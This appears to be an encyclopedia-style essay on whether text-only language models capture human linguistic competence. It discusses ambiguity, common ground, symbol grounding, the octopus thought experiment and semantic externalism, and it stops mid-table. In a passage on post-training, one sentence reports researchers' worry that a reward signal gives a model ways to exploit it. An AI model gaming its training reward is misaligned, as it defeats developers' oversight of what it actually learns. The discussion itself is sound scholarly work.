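# Language models and human linguistic competence without shared context or bodily experience

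## How people use shared context to understand ambiguous language

Many expressions in human languages have more than one meaning, though people seldom notice. They work out the intended meaning from context, such as where they are, what they have just been doing and what they know about each other. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from written text, which leaves out most of this context. Researchers in linguistics, psychology, philosophy and computer science disagree about whether these models still reflect human linguistic competence, the knowledge that lets a person use a language.

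A dinner guest has six empty wine glasses at her elbow when the host, who is holding a bottle, says "Pass me the glasses." She passes the wine glasses and probably never thinks of spectacles. Somebody in another city who reads the same four words on a screen, with nothing before or after them, can only guess which glasses are meant or ask, because English allows both meanings.

### Kinds of ambiguity

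An expression is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings, called readings. "Glasses" is lexically ambiguous because the word itself has more than one reading. Syntactic ambiguity comes from the grammar. In "They saw her duck", an example from Poesio's *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity*, "her duck" can mean a bird she owns or her act of lowering her head. Scope ambiguity depends on how much of the sentence words like "not" and "every" apply to. "Everybody didn't leave" can mean that nobody left, or that some people left and others stayed.

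Referential ambiguity arises when a phrase could pick out more than one thing. In an example from Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002), Alice waves towards a corner of the room and says "she is the senior senator from California", but Bob cannot see well enough to tell which of several women she means, even though he knows what "she" means in English. With pragmatic ambiguity, the speaker's purpose can be unclear even when the reference is clear. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "It's nice out today", which could be an invitation to go for a walk, a comparison with yesterday, or a joke about the rain.

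Underspecification is a different thing, although everyday talk calls it ambiguity too. An underspecified expression has one meaning that leaves out a detail the hearer needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a man with three sisters in three cities who announces a visit to "one of my sisters". Nobody could misunderstand the phrase, and nobody could tell from it where he is going. The same entry mentions an order of filet mignon, which does not specify cooked or raw. A waiter who brings the meat raw has made a mistake and a butcher who hands it over raw has not, and both heard the same order. Fried and colleagues list "pass the knife" under ambiguity, since the cook might want a butter, bread or steak knife. On the definition used here it is underspecified, because "knife" covers all of them in a single sense. "Pass me the glasses" has both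 problems. The word has two readings, and once the guest has settled on drinking glasses she still needs to know which ones and how many. (Terminology varies: Poesio calls a mere lack of detail "indeterminate" and keeps "underspecified" for sentences whose truth depends on how the gap is filled.)

Linguists have tests for distinguishing ambiguity from lack of specificity. Poesio describes one that joins two possibly ambiguous phrases with "and". "They saw her swallow and her duck" can be about two birds or two actions, but not easily about one of each, which suggests that "her duck" has two separate readings. A sentence that is merely unspecific stays that way when more is joined to it. "My sister is the Ruritanian secretary of state" doesn't specify whether the sister is older or younger, and adding that she is also "a prominent composer" doesn't change that. The tests fail on some words,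 such as "dog", which can mean any dog or specifically a male one.

This is puzzling because people get past so many possible readings without effort. Poesio estimates that a long sentence about politicians who can fool most voters on most issues most of the time would have hundreds of thousands of readings if every ordering of its scope-taking words counted. Grammar and plain contradiction rule out many of these, and shared context has to rule out much of the rest.

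### Common ground and its three bases

Most of the context around a conversation is useless to the hearer because only one party knows about it. The useful part is common ground, which is what the parties take themselves to share and know that they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates why they must know that they share it by comparing a woman who emails two friends separately that she will be in town tomorrow with one who writes to both in a single message. Each friend has the same information either way, but only after the joint message can one of them say "So, where shall we take her?" and expect the other to follow.

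The philosopher of language Stalnaker defined common ground precisely. A proposition is common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes that, and so on without end. He chose "accept" over "believe" because people can cooperate in a conversation by accepting something they think is false. If Alice refers to "the man drinking a martini" and Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, Bob may accept her description without correcting it, since he can tell whom she means and the drink doesn't matter.

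*Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, a 1981 chapter by Clark and Marshall, shows why the definition needs an endless series of layers. Ann and Bob read in the early edition of the paper that *A Day at the Races* is playing at the Roxy tonight. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*, and Bob circles the correction. Ann later sees the circle in his copy, but Bob doesn't know that she has seen it. She then asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight. Both of them know the right film, and Ann knows that Bob knows it. Bob will still probably think she means *A Day at the Races*, because he believes she is relying on the early edition. Adding one more layer of knowledge fixes this case, but Clark and Marshall then construct another case where that layer isn't enough, and the same problem recurs with each layer added.

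Nobody can check an infinite list before saying "the movie", and people evidently don't check much of a finite one either. In a study that Clark and Marshall cite, no more than half of the twelve-year-olds tested could handle one person thinking about another's thoughts about them, yet children of six to eight already use phrases like "the dog" properly much of the time. Even adults can easily lose track of anything deeper than the fourth layer of such thinking.

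Clark and Marshall's solution is that people look for a good basis and infer the whole list from it in one step. If Ann and Bob sit with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it, then each has grounds for every layer at once. Ann only has to assume that Bob is paying attention at the same time as she is, and that he is rational and would draw the same conclusions. Clark and Marshall find three main bases. Physical copresence, as with the candle, is the strongest. Earlier talk, which they call linguistic copresence, works because mentioning a thing brings it to both people's attention. After saying "I bought a candle yesterday", Ann can refer to "the candle", but she must also assume that Bob understood her and can remember what she said. Community membership covers what everybody in a group knows and expects the others to know, from the date of American independence to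 the meaning of "the library" on one campus.

Speakers also combine these bases for shared context. Someone who says "I bought a candle yesterday, but the wick had broken off" first mentions the candle, then relies on the listener's general knowledge that candles have wicks to understand which wick is meant.

### What a text-only model has of each

A text-only model is a language model trained and used on written text alone. Software first splits an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, which works like a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens before it. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable, repeating this over trillions of tokens. In post-training, developers use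 instructions, human preferences or rewards to turn the text predictor into an assistant. Throughout this process, a text-only model receives only text and feedback on text, with no access to the physical surroundings the text describes. Most leading assistants now also accept images, which makes them vision-language models, but text-only models are still better suited to studying what can be learned from words alone.

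| Basis of common ground | How it settles "the glasses" | What a text-only model has |
|---|---|---|
| Community membership | Everyone at the table knows that people drink wine from glasses | In part: much of the knowledge, little of the membership |
| Earlier talk | A minute ago the host said "I bought new wine glasses" | In full, for the conversation in its input |
| Physical co-presence | Host and guest both see the glasses, and see each other see them | Not at all |

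The earlier part of a typed conversation is easy to share with a language model because it is all text. The model receives all of it, up to the maximum length of its input. A conversation from last week is available only if the software has stored it and adds it to the input.

Community membership is harder to assess. A large model has trained on more text about wine, campus libraries or particle physics than any one person could read, so it has most of the knowledge that people in these communities have written down. In a November 2025 entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Herbert Clark thinks that this is not enough, because chatbots have no hometown, degree, job or religion. By his account, the only community that an English-speaking chatbot shares with its users is that of English speakers. His example is a nuclear physicist who wonders whether she can talk about leptons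 to a chatbot as she would to a colleague. Chatbots already seem to know enough physics for that. But under Clark and Marshall's account, two people can rely on community membership only if everyone in the community knows the fact and both of them know they belong, and the physicist's doubt is about belonging. She can remove some of this doubt by typing that she is a physicist, which lets the model assume the right community for her but does not affect whether the model belongs to it.

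A language model and its user have no physical co-presence. If the user describes the scene, the glasses become common ground through earlier talk, which Clark and Marshall rank as weaker evidence than seeing them together. The user also has to think to mention them. Fried and colleagues made the broader point in 2022 that language models had little direct access to most kinds of context and worked from text that was a noisy record of the world.

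It is unclear whether a language model can have common ground. Stalnaker defines common ground by what people accept and believe, and it is disputed whether a language model believes anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a rival, normative view, on which common ground is a structure of normative states such as commitments. This raises the question of whether a chatbot can be committed to something. The table records only whether the information behind each basis reaches the model. Clark suggests that people pretend the chatbot is a real but unusual partner and build up whatever common ground fits the pretence.

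### Two senses of grounding

The word "grounding" causes a good deal of confusion in this field, because researchers use it for two unrelated things.

Symbol grounding is the connection between words and the things, perceptions and actions they are about. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) describes asking university students what "red" means. They answer with wavelengths, cells in the eye or computer colour codes. A small child knows none of this but can easily pick out red things. Kennington concludes that people learn what "red" means by experiencing things that others call red. On this view, the dinner guest's word "glasses" connects to objects she has held, washed and dropped.

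In conversational grounding, people make sure, turn by turn, that they have understood each other well enough for their purpose. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, compare it to a piano duet, where the players need the same piece and also have to adjust to each other as they play. Clark's encyclopedia entry gives a real exchange in which Roger, stumbling over his words, asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. She isn't sure she heard him, so she asks "Have a car?" and answers no only after he confirms it. Clarifying questions like hers are an ordinary part of conversation. Grounding also saves effort later. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's matching task, partners who repeatedly describe the same odd shapes to each other come to use shorter and shorter names for them.

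A system could have conversational grounding without symbol grounding, or the reverse. A text-only model that replies "Do you mean the wine glasses or your reading glasses?" is doing conversational grounding, whether or not its words are connected to things in the world. A camera program that labels spectacles correctly has some symbol grounding, but it may never check whether anyone understood the label.

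### Competence and performance

Whether a model "reflects human linguistic competence" depends on what competence means. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Tiredness, distraction and short memory all affect performance. A drinker who loses track of who knows what after a glass of sherry still knows English as well as before. A model's test answers are also imperfect evidence of its competence, since a wrong answer may come from an oddly worded question rather than missing knowledge, and a right one sometimes comes from a shortcut that would fail on the next example.

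More recently, cognitive scientists have divided competence into formal competence, which is command of a language's rules and patterns, and functional competence, which is the ability to use the language to achieve things in the world. Somebody with formal competence in English knows that "glasses" takes a plural verb, that "Pass me the glasses" is a request with an unspoken "you" as its subject, and presumably that "glasses" has two meanings. Using the table, the host and the bottle to choose the right meaning takes functional competence. An ambiguous sentence like this is a useful test case because understanding it takes both kinds of competence.

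### Why an efficient language is ambiguous

Chomsky once offered ambiguity as evidence that language is not well designed for communication: if the aim were never to misunderstand one another, a language with so many double meanings would be a poor tool. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, replied that he had it backwards. Their argument uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If *M* stands for the possible meanings and *P(m)* for the probability of each, a hearer without any context faces an uncertainty of

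$$H(M) = -\sum_{m} P(m)\,\log_2 P(m)$$

When the hearer also knows the context *C*, the remaining uncertainty is

$$H(M \mid C) = -\sum_{c} P(c) \sum_{m} P(m \mid c)\,\log_2 P(m \mid c)$$

The inner sum is the uncertainty within one context, and the outer sum averages over contexts according to how often each occurs. If context carries any information about meaning, *H(M | C)* must be smaller than *H(M)*. An efficient language only has to supply the smaller amount, since anything more would repeat what the context already gives. By Claude Shannon's source coding theorem, reliably removing *H(M)* bits of uncertainty takes at least *H(M)* bits of signal. So words that are just sufficient in context must look ambiguous outside it.

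The dinner table shows the sizes involved, with invented probabilities. Suppose that drinking glasses and spectacles are equally likely when someone says "the glasses" and nothing else is known. That is exactly 1 bit of uncertainty. A written description ("they had just sat down to eat") makes drinking glasses 80% likely, and the uncertainty falls to

$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

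Seeing the table makes them 95% likely, and the same calculation gives about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The description therefore provides 0.28 bits of information, and seeing the table provides 0.71.

These values are for single contexts, whereas *H(M | C)* is an average over contexts. The two are equal if people want their spectacles equally often and the context then points just as strongly to that meaning. A particular piece of context can also increase uncertainty, because the inequality holds only on average. If the host puts the bottle down and squints at a label, for example, the guest's confidence may drop from 95% back towards 50%.

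Piantadosi and colleagues add an argument from effort. Some words are easier to say and process than others, so if context keeps two meanings apart, a language saves effort by using the easier word for both. They therefore predicted that easier words would have more meanings, and tested this with dictionary databases of English, German and Dutch. Shorter and more frequent word forms had more meanings in all three languages. Typical-sounding words also had more meanings in German and Dutch, but not in English once they controlled for length and frequency. They ran the same test on syllables, where the effect of length in German was the opposite of what they predicted. The pattern for whole words is fairly solid, though three closely related languages are a narrow sample.

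Other experiments they cite suggest that speakers rely on context to resolve ambiguity. When a picture showed a large bat and a small bat, people took care to say "small bat". They were much less careful to say "baseball bat" when the other object was the animal. In the terms above, speakers guard against underspecification but leave the hearer to resolve lexical ambiguity. A host with both wine glasses and spectacles on the table might well say "the glasses" without thinking about the ambiguity.

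*Language is only used for communication*, a post on a linguistics blog at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, objects that the argument works badly for structural ambiguity, since it is hard to see what anyone saves when "everybody" and "only" are ambiguous in scope. The objection seems fair because the evidence covers words and syllables, though it is weaker for a word like "glasses". Piantadosi and colleagues say that they have not shown every kind of ambiguity to be useful, and that the entropy argument predicts little beyond the existence of ambiguity.

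For language models, the important part of the argument is its assumption that speaker and hearer have much the same expectations about language and the world, and the same ability to use the context. Two people at one table come close to this. The host's four words were kept short for someone who could see the bottle, so a text-only model that receives them is left with the full bit of uncertainty, or 0.72 bits if somebody has described the scene. Piantadosi and colleagues point to work by Brendan Juba and others showing that ambiguity can still be useful when the two sides' expectations differ by a bounded amount. Only experiments can settle how far a text-only model's expectations differ from a person's.

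## The view that human competence depends on shared experience

Some linguists and cognitive scientists think that a model trained only on text lacks something essential to human competence, no matter how much text it is trained on. The best-known argument for this view is in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that Koller suggested writing a peer-reviewed paper to settle her endless Twitter arguments with people who insisted that language models really understand, but the dispute continued after the paper was published.

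### From "trained on form" to "cannot learn meaning"

Bender and Koller begin with definitions. Form is any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, pixels or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with it, such as getting somebody to open a window, and it concerns something outside language. Meaning is the relation between the two. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of intents, then

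$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

*M* is a set of pairs *(e, i)*, each joining an expression to an intent that people can use it to convey. Understanding means getting from *e* to *i*. A listener first works out the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever people use it, then uses the situation and some guesses about the speaker's state of mind to reach the intent. "Pass me the glasses" has two conventional meanings, and the dinner guest needs the table and the bottle to work out what her host wants.

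The argument has four steps:

1. Meaning connects forms to something that is not form.
2. A language model, by their definition, trains only on predicting strings, so it sees only forms.
3. Forms alone do not carry enough information to work out which intents, or even which conventional meanings, go with them.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning.

The first step is a definition, and the second was a fair description of GPT-2 and BERT, the models they discuss. The argument depends almost entirely on the third step, which they support with a story about an octopus.

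Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other over an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, because small talk only has to be coherent. But when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often sent in response to similar messages. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

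Bender and Koller add two simpler cases. In the first, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing any program's output, and is then asked to run a program. In the second, a model trains on English text and a separate set of photographs, with nothing linking them, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that these tests are ridiculous, but anyone who knows Java or English can do such things. Their point is that the training data leaves out what a learner would need.

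They also deny that children learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a live experimenter but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers learned a new label from someone attending to the same thing they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. These findings are good evidence that small children need a partner, but weaker evidence about what text lacks, since the television had pictures too, and a different kind of learner with trillions of words might not need a partner.

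### Five world scopes

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) proposes five "world scopes" to describe what a learner would need if text is not enough. Each scope gives the learner access to more of the world than the one before.

| World scope | What the learner has | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Small, carefully annotated collections of text | Grammar and word classes: "orange" and "baseball" are both common nouns |
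| Internet | As much writing as developers can collect | Facts and associations: oranges and baseballs both roll |
| Perception | Sight, sound and touch | Things people rarely write down, such as whether this car will fit through that tunnel |
| Embodiment | A body, real or simulated, that can act | Results of trying things, such as whether a paper or a ceramic plate makes a better frisbee |
| Social | People who have goals and respond | What words do: "BULL" on a fence warns of an animal on the other side |

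Their main example is whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. An orange handles like a baseball because their texture and weight are similar, but like a banana it has a peel, squashes and is edible. They think a learner needs to have handled such things to appreciate both answers. But a model could have read both answers, since they fit easily into a sentence. A later section covers experiments on how much sensory knowledge a model can get from reading.

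Bisk and colleagues also give an ambiguous sentence that they said text-only learners still struggled with. A driver explains choosing a compact parking space by saying "it looked (big/small) enough". "It" means the space if the word is "big" and the car if the word is "small". Bisk and colleagues expected more text to bring diminishing returns on problems like this. GPT-3 had about ten times as many parameters as the largest earlier model and gained 8 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from a longer passage, but it still got about a quarter of the items wrong.

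This view has not held up well as a forecast. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that leading models have matched or exceeded people on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. Their success shows that the slowing gains of 2020 were a poor predictor of later progress, but it doesn't show what models could learn from text alone, because these models also had post-training and many were trained on images.

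### Language as something people do together

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, think the idea of learning a language from data is mistaken. They work in enactive cognitive science, which explains minds through the activity of living bodies dealing with their surroundings. In their view, claims about the linguistic abilities of models rest on two false assumptions. The first, "language completeness", is that a language is a finished thing that a model could capture. The second, "data completeness", is that a dataset can hold everything essential about a language. They prefer the verb "languaging", and compare recorded text to water taken out of a river, which is not the river no matter how much is taken.

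Birhane and McGann name three features of languaging that models lack. The first is embodiment, which lets people fall back on shared experience when words fail and agree on new ways to refer to things. The second is participation, which means that people steer a conversation together and help each other when they stumble. Birhane and McGann cite a finding that people ask for clarification about every 84 seconds in ordinary conversation. The third is precarity, which means having something at stake, from one's standing in a group to one's survival.

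Birhane and McGann's main example is "algospeak", the substitute words people use to avoid triggering automatic filters on their posts. On some platforms "unalive" means dead and "accountants" means sex workers. The writers are deliberately ambiguous, and their intended readers understand them because they share a community and a problem. Birhane and McGann accept that a model can use such a word once a prompt introduces it, but they doubt that a model would invent one unprompted, because it has nothing it urgently needs to say.

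Birhane and McGann maintain that fluent output can never show that a system is a linguistic agent, yet they use bad output to show that models are not. They print a ChatGPT conversation from April 2023 that loses its thread, and cite a study in which over 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were the same 25. If good output is no evidence of agency, bad output should be weak evidence against it. Their case is stronger when it rests on what models are and how developers build them than on the failures of a 2023 chatbot.

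### Learning through situated communication

In *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?* (2024), Beuls and Van Eecke offer a more testable version of this view, since they also build systems that learn in the way they recommend. Following the psychologist Michael Tomasello, they divide language learning into intention reading and pattern finding. A child hears "bear gone" as her toy bear disappears and guesses that the words are about the disappearance. When she later hears "ball gone" as a ball disappears, she can compare the two and work out "bear", "ball" and the pattern "X gone". Children sometimes guess wrong, and further use corrects them. For example, one Flemish two-year-old heard parents say "goed weekend" when leaving day care, and began saying it at home whenever leaving the room for a few minutes.

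A text-only model gets a lot of practice at finding patterns but never sees the situations that would let it infer what a speaker intends. Beuls and Van Eecke trace several weaknesses to this, including invented facts and poor pragmatic inference. For example, if a colleague mentions that the lab door was locked this morning, you ask yourself why she mentioned it and infer that it is usually unlocked. Beuls and Van Eecke argue that the distribution of words in text contains no information about why anyone wrote them.

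In one of two experiments with simulated agents, ten agents started with no words. In each round, two of them looked at a scene of three to ten objects, and the speaker tried to direct the listener to one of them, inventing a word if necessary. The listener pointed to an object, and the speaker showed whether it was the right one. Both then strengthened words that had worked and weakened competing words. After a million rounds, the agents had about 47 words each and succeeded 99.65% of the time on new scenes of geometric shapes. One agent used its word "demoxu" mostly for small round objects.

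The other experiment teaches grammar. A tutor asks a learner English questions about a scene, such as "How many blocks are there?", and then gives the answer. The learner looks for a series of operations that would produce this answer, such as picking out the cubes and counting them, and generalises from one question to the next. The learner reached full success after about 25,000 exchanges, though the experimenters had already given it the basic operations and concepts such as colour and size.

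These agents have a different kind of linguistic knowledge from a language model's. For them, "demoxu" stands for a set of measurements, whereas a text-only model learns a word from its relations to other words. The experiments don't show that human-like competence requires the agents' kind of knowledge, and Beuls and Van Eecke don't expect such agents to match large models soon.

It is also unclear how much the "situation" contributes. In other runs of the first experiment, the objects were chemical analyses of wine and records of credit card transactions, both taken from tables of numbers. The agents did just as well. One agent came to use "zapose" for wine with about 12 grams of sugar per litre, without any sensory experience of wine. This suggests that feedback from a partner matters more than having a body, at least for a language this small.

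### Three different claims

These arguments run together three claims that need different evidence.

The boldest claim is that the words a model produces have no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. A model could answer every question perfectly and still lack them, so good behaviour would count against the argument only for someone who already thinks that behaving in the right way is enough for having the intentions. Most of the dispute is therefore about theories of meaning. One reply is that a model's words refer to things through the community of speakers who wrote its training text.

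A more moderate claim is that models have a different kind of meaning. Bender and Koller come close to it when they write that models learn a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning. So does *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, which separates context, the world people live in, from "co-text", the surrounding words that a model computes with. Behaviour is only indirect evidence about this claim. It would support the claim if models and people made very different mistakes with ambiguous sentences, and weaken it without refuting it if they made the same ones, since different knowledge can lead to the same answer.

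The remaining claim is that models fail in particular situations. Behaviour can refute this, and in one case it already has. Bender and Koller wrote in an appendix that GPT-2 could not do simple arithmetic, and argued that the same was true of "any pure LM". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in June 2020, was a pure language model in their sense. Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave it their arithmetic questions and it answered them correctly.

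### Testing the octopus argument

Branwen also tried the bear example on GPT-3, which gave reasonable advice, though only after some careful prompting. GPT-2 had replied to the cry for help with "You're not going to get away with this!" Michael doesn't think GPT-3's success refutes the argument, because the bear was an illustration. Bender said much the same in a discussion at the conference, explaining that the example was meant to show what is missing from the octopus's input. Koller still expected that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose a system trained only on form. This prediction is very hard to refute because it requires only that some test exists that the system would fail. Unless somebody names the test in advance, a sceptic can respond to every success by asking for a harder one.

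The story is also persuasive partly because the octopus has read so little. It knows only what two islanders have typed to each other, so it cannot give useful advice about bears. A real model has read advice by people who have met bears and instructions by people who have made weapons. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text does not matter, because more text only adds more form. But a reader who feels sure that the octopus would fail may be reacting to its lack of information about bears rather than its lack of grounding.

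The octopus only has to produce the right words, but Bender and Koller argue that it couldn't learn to do this without meaning, because people always have new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This argument leaves out the possibility of generalising. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models have a limited capacity for memorising and produce text that is not in their training data. The two sides disagree about whether a system that generalises well enough about ropes and bears has thereby learned some of what "rope" and "bear" mean, and the octopus thought experiment can't settle this.

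### Whether training text is form alone

The argument is about systems that see only form, but real training text is a mixed case because it includes dialogues, in which one person's reply often shows whether the other was understood. When Nina asks "Have a car?" and Roger confirms it, the transcript shows them avoiding a misunderstanding. Bender and Koller must count plain dialogue as form, because dialogue is all the octopus hears. They accept, however, that a dialogue corpus with notes on which exchanges succeeded would contain more than form.

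They make a similar concession about questions paired with answers. A reading comprehension dataset specifies how one piece of text relates to another, so a model trained on it might learn some aspects of meaning. They allow two views of labels such as "tl;dr", which writers put before a summary. Either the model learns to find summaries without understanding them, or the label is itself a signal beyond pure form.

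Code is the hardest case for Bender and Koller. Public Java code contains unit tests, short checks that specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agree that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They call this partial grounding. The condition seems unnecessary for a model that predicts text. Training on a test such as "add(3, 4) == 7" makes the 7 more probable after the text before it, and over many such tests the best way to predict the results is to work out the sums, even if nobody has told the model what a unit test is.

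Post-training makes the argument even less applicable to today's assistants. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, but an assistant has also learned from people's judgements of its answers. Millière and Buckner warn that rewarding prediction in the first stage of training does not mean that a model only predicts tokens. Beuls and Van Eecke agree that images and human feedback reduce the limitations they describe, but they doubt that any reward could capture human communication without giving a model ways to exploit the reward.

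Bender and Koller had already allowed for additions like these. They wrote that if developers add grounding data of some kind, a model can conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the data represents communicative intent. For a current assistant, their argument therefore raises the question of how much its training data shows about what people were trying to do with their words, rather than proving that it can't learn meaning.

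## The view that text carries enough of the missing context

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Those who agree have to explain how words could mean anything to a learner that has been exposed only to other words. Some argue that meaning depends less on contact with things than critics assume. Others think a text-only model already has such contact through the people who wrote the text.

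### Meaning from relations among concepts

The octopus argument rests on the assumption that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that this is wrong. People understand "justice" and "wit" although nobody can point at either. They understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists, and "perpetual motion machine" although none could. People can also reason about things that don't exist. For example, Piantadosi and Hill reason that if San Francisco had a king, he would live in the Presidio.

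Words for ordinary objects raise the same difficulty. Everyone can picture a typical postage stamp, but a country could make its stamps out of clear glass or sell and track them entirely online, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these possibilities, so people can't have learned it as a list of stamps. They learned, roughly, that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that somebody will deliver it. This meaning depends on the concepts of payment, letter and delivery, and changes when they do. Once credit cards became a way to pay, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them.

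Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. It holds that a concept's meaning is the role it plays among a person's other concepts. In physics, *f* = *ma* relates force, mass and acceleration to one another without quite defining any of them. Most people can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but they can still use the equation to reason.

Text might well teach relations like these. Piantadosi and Hill point out that physicists can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, because gravity produced the movement. Human concepts produced the text, so a learner might work back from the text to the concepts. They also cite Packard and colleagues, who showed in 1980 that researchers can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of a single dimension. This makes the idea plausible but doesn't show how much of human meaning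 survives in writing. Piantadosi and Hill consider that an empirical question, answerable only by examining how a model's internal states relate to each other.

Lexical ambiguity fits this theory well. The two readings of "glasses" have very different roles. People fill drinking glasses and wash them after dinner, while they wear eyeglasses and need a prescription for them. Because writers mention different things around each, a model that has never seen either object could learn both readings and choose between them when it has a sentence or two of context.

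The example of "justice" shows only that some words can have meaning without a referent, not that a whole vocabulary could. "Aphid-sized accordion" makes sense to people who know what aphids and accordions are, most of whom have at least seen pictures of them. Piantadosi and Hill claim less than their title suggests. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role and accept that the octopus lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. They also think the most human-like understanding may need experience of perceiving and acting.

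### Reference passed down a chain of speakers

Semantic externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this view to language models. In the paper's example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it wrongly credits him with proving that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke then texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete."

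Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke's only real belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If beliefs fixed reference, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. But the message is about Peano, and it is false. Luke got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would refer to nobody, because they have no part in such a chain.

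The philosopher Hilary Putnam extended the idea to common nouns. Somebody who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false by calling an elm a beech, because "beech" means what experts in the community use it for. Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have used "water" in the same way and drawn the same conclusions from it, yet they would have referred to different liquids. Conceptual role alone therefore doesn't seem to fix reference.

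A model trained on the sentence that Luke read receives the same name with the same history. Its "Peano" refers to Peano, Mandelkern and Linzen argue, if the model belongs to a speech community whose use of the name goes back to him. They don't claim to have shown that it does, but they consider what membership might require:

- **The usual inferences.** Members may have to conclude "This is a tree" from "This is an elm". A text-only model should be able to do this, since it only has to connect words with words.
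- **An intention based on beliefs.** Speakers may have to intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs about the person. Luke would fail this test too, so it can't be necessary.
- **An intention to follow the community.** Speakers may have to intend, perhaps without being aware of it, to use the word as others do.

Only the last of these is a real obstacle. Saul Kripke, another founder of externalism, imagined hearing the name "Napoleon" and deciding to give it to a pet aardvark. He would have got the name from the chain without joining it, because he wouldn't intend to keep its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have this kind of intention, and warn against asking more of models than of children. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it can't, because a system trained to predict tokens could at most have intentions about tokens. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes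 a position in between, arguing that a model's names don't belong to the human chain but that its output can still be true or false in a derivative way.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, rejects an earlier step, arguing that a word's history doesn't generally ground its reference. He draws on work about contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing is the case rather than another. The history of "water" might explain why the word refers to one liquid rather than another without explaining how it refers to anything at all.

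Mandelkern and Linzen end by imagining Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only through text on a screen. If Izzy learned to write fluently, most people would accept that his "Peano" referred to Peano. This is good evidence that a speaker doesn't need to have seen or touched anything to refer to it. It is weaker evidence about models, since Izzy is human and we readily assume that he has intentions.

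Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish much competence in a model. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, and Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. A model could meet their condition for reference and still be very bad at working out whom "he" refers to in the next sentence.

### The vector grounding problem

A harder question is whether anything inside a model is about the world before a human interprets it. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this problem for older AI programs that manipulated symbols. He compared their situation to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where looking up a word only leads to more Chinese. Language models work with vectors, or long lists of numbers, but these seem just as cut off from the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes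 five things that researchers mean by "grounding".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Dog" and actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations from sensing or moving | "Dog" and a mental image of a dog |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Dog", "pet" and "furry" |
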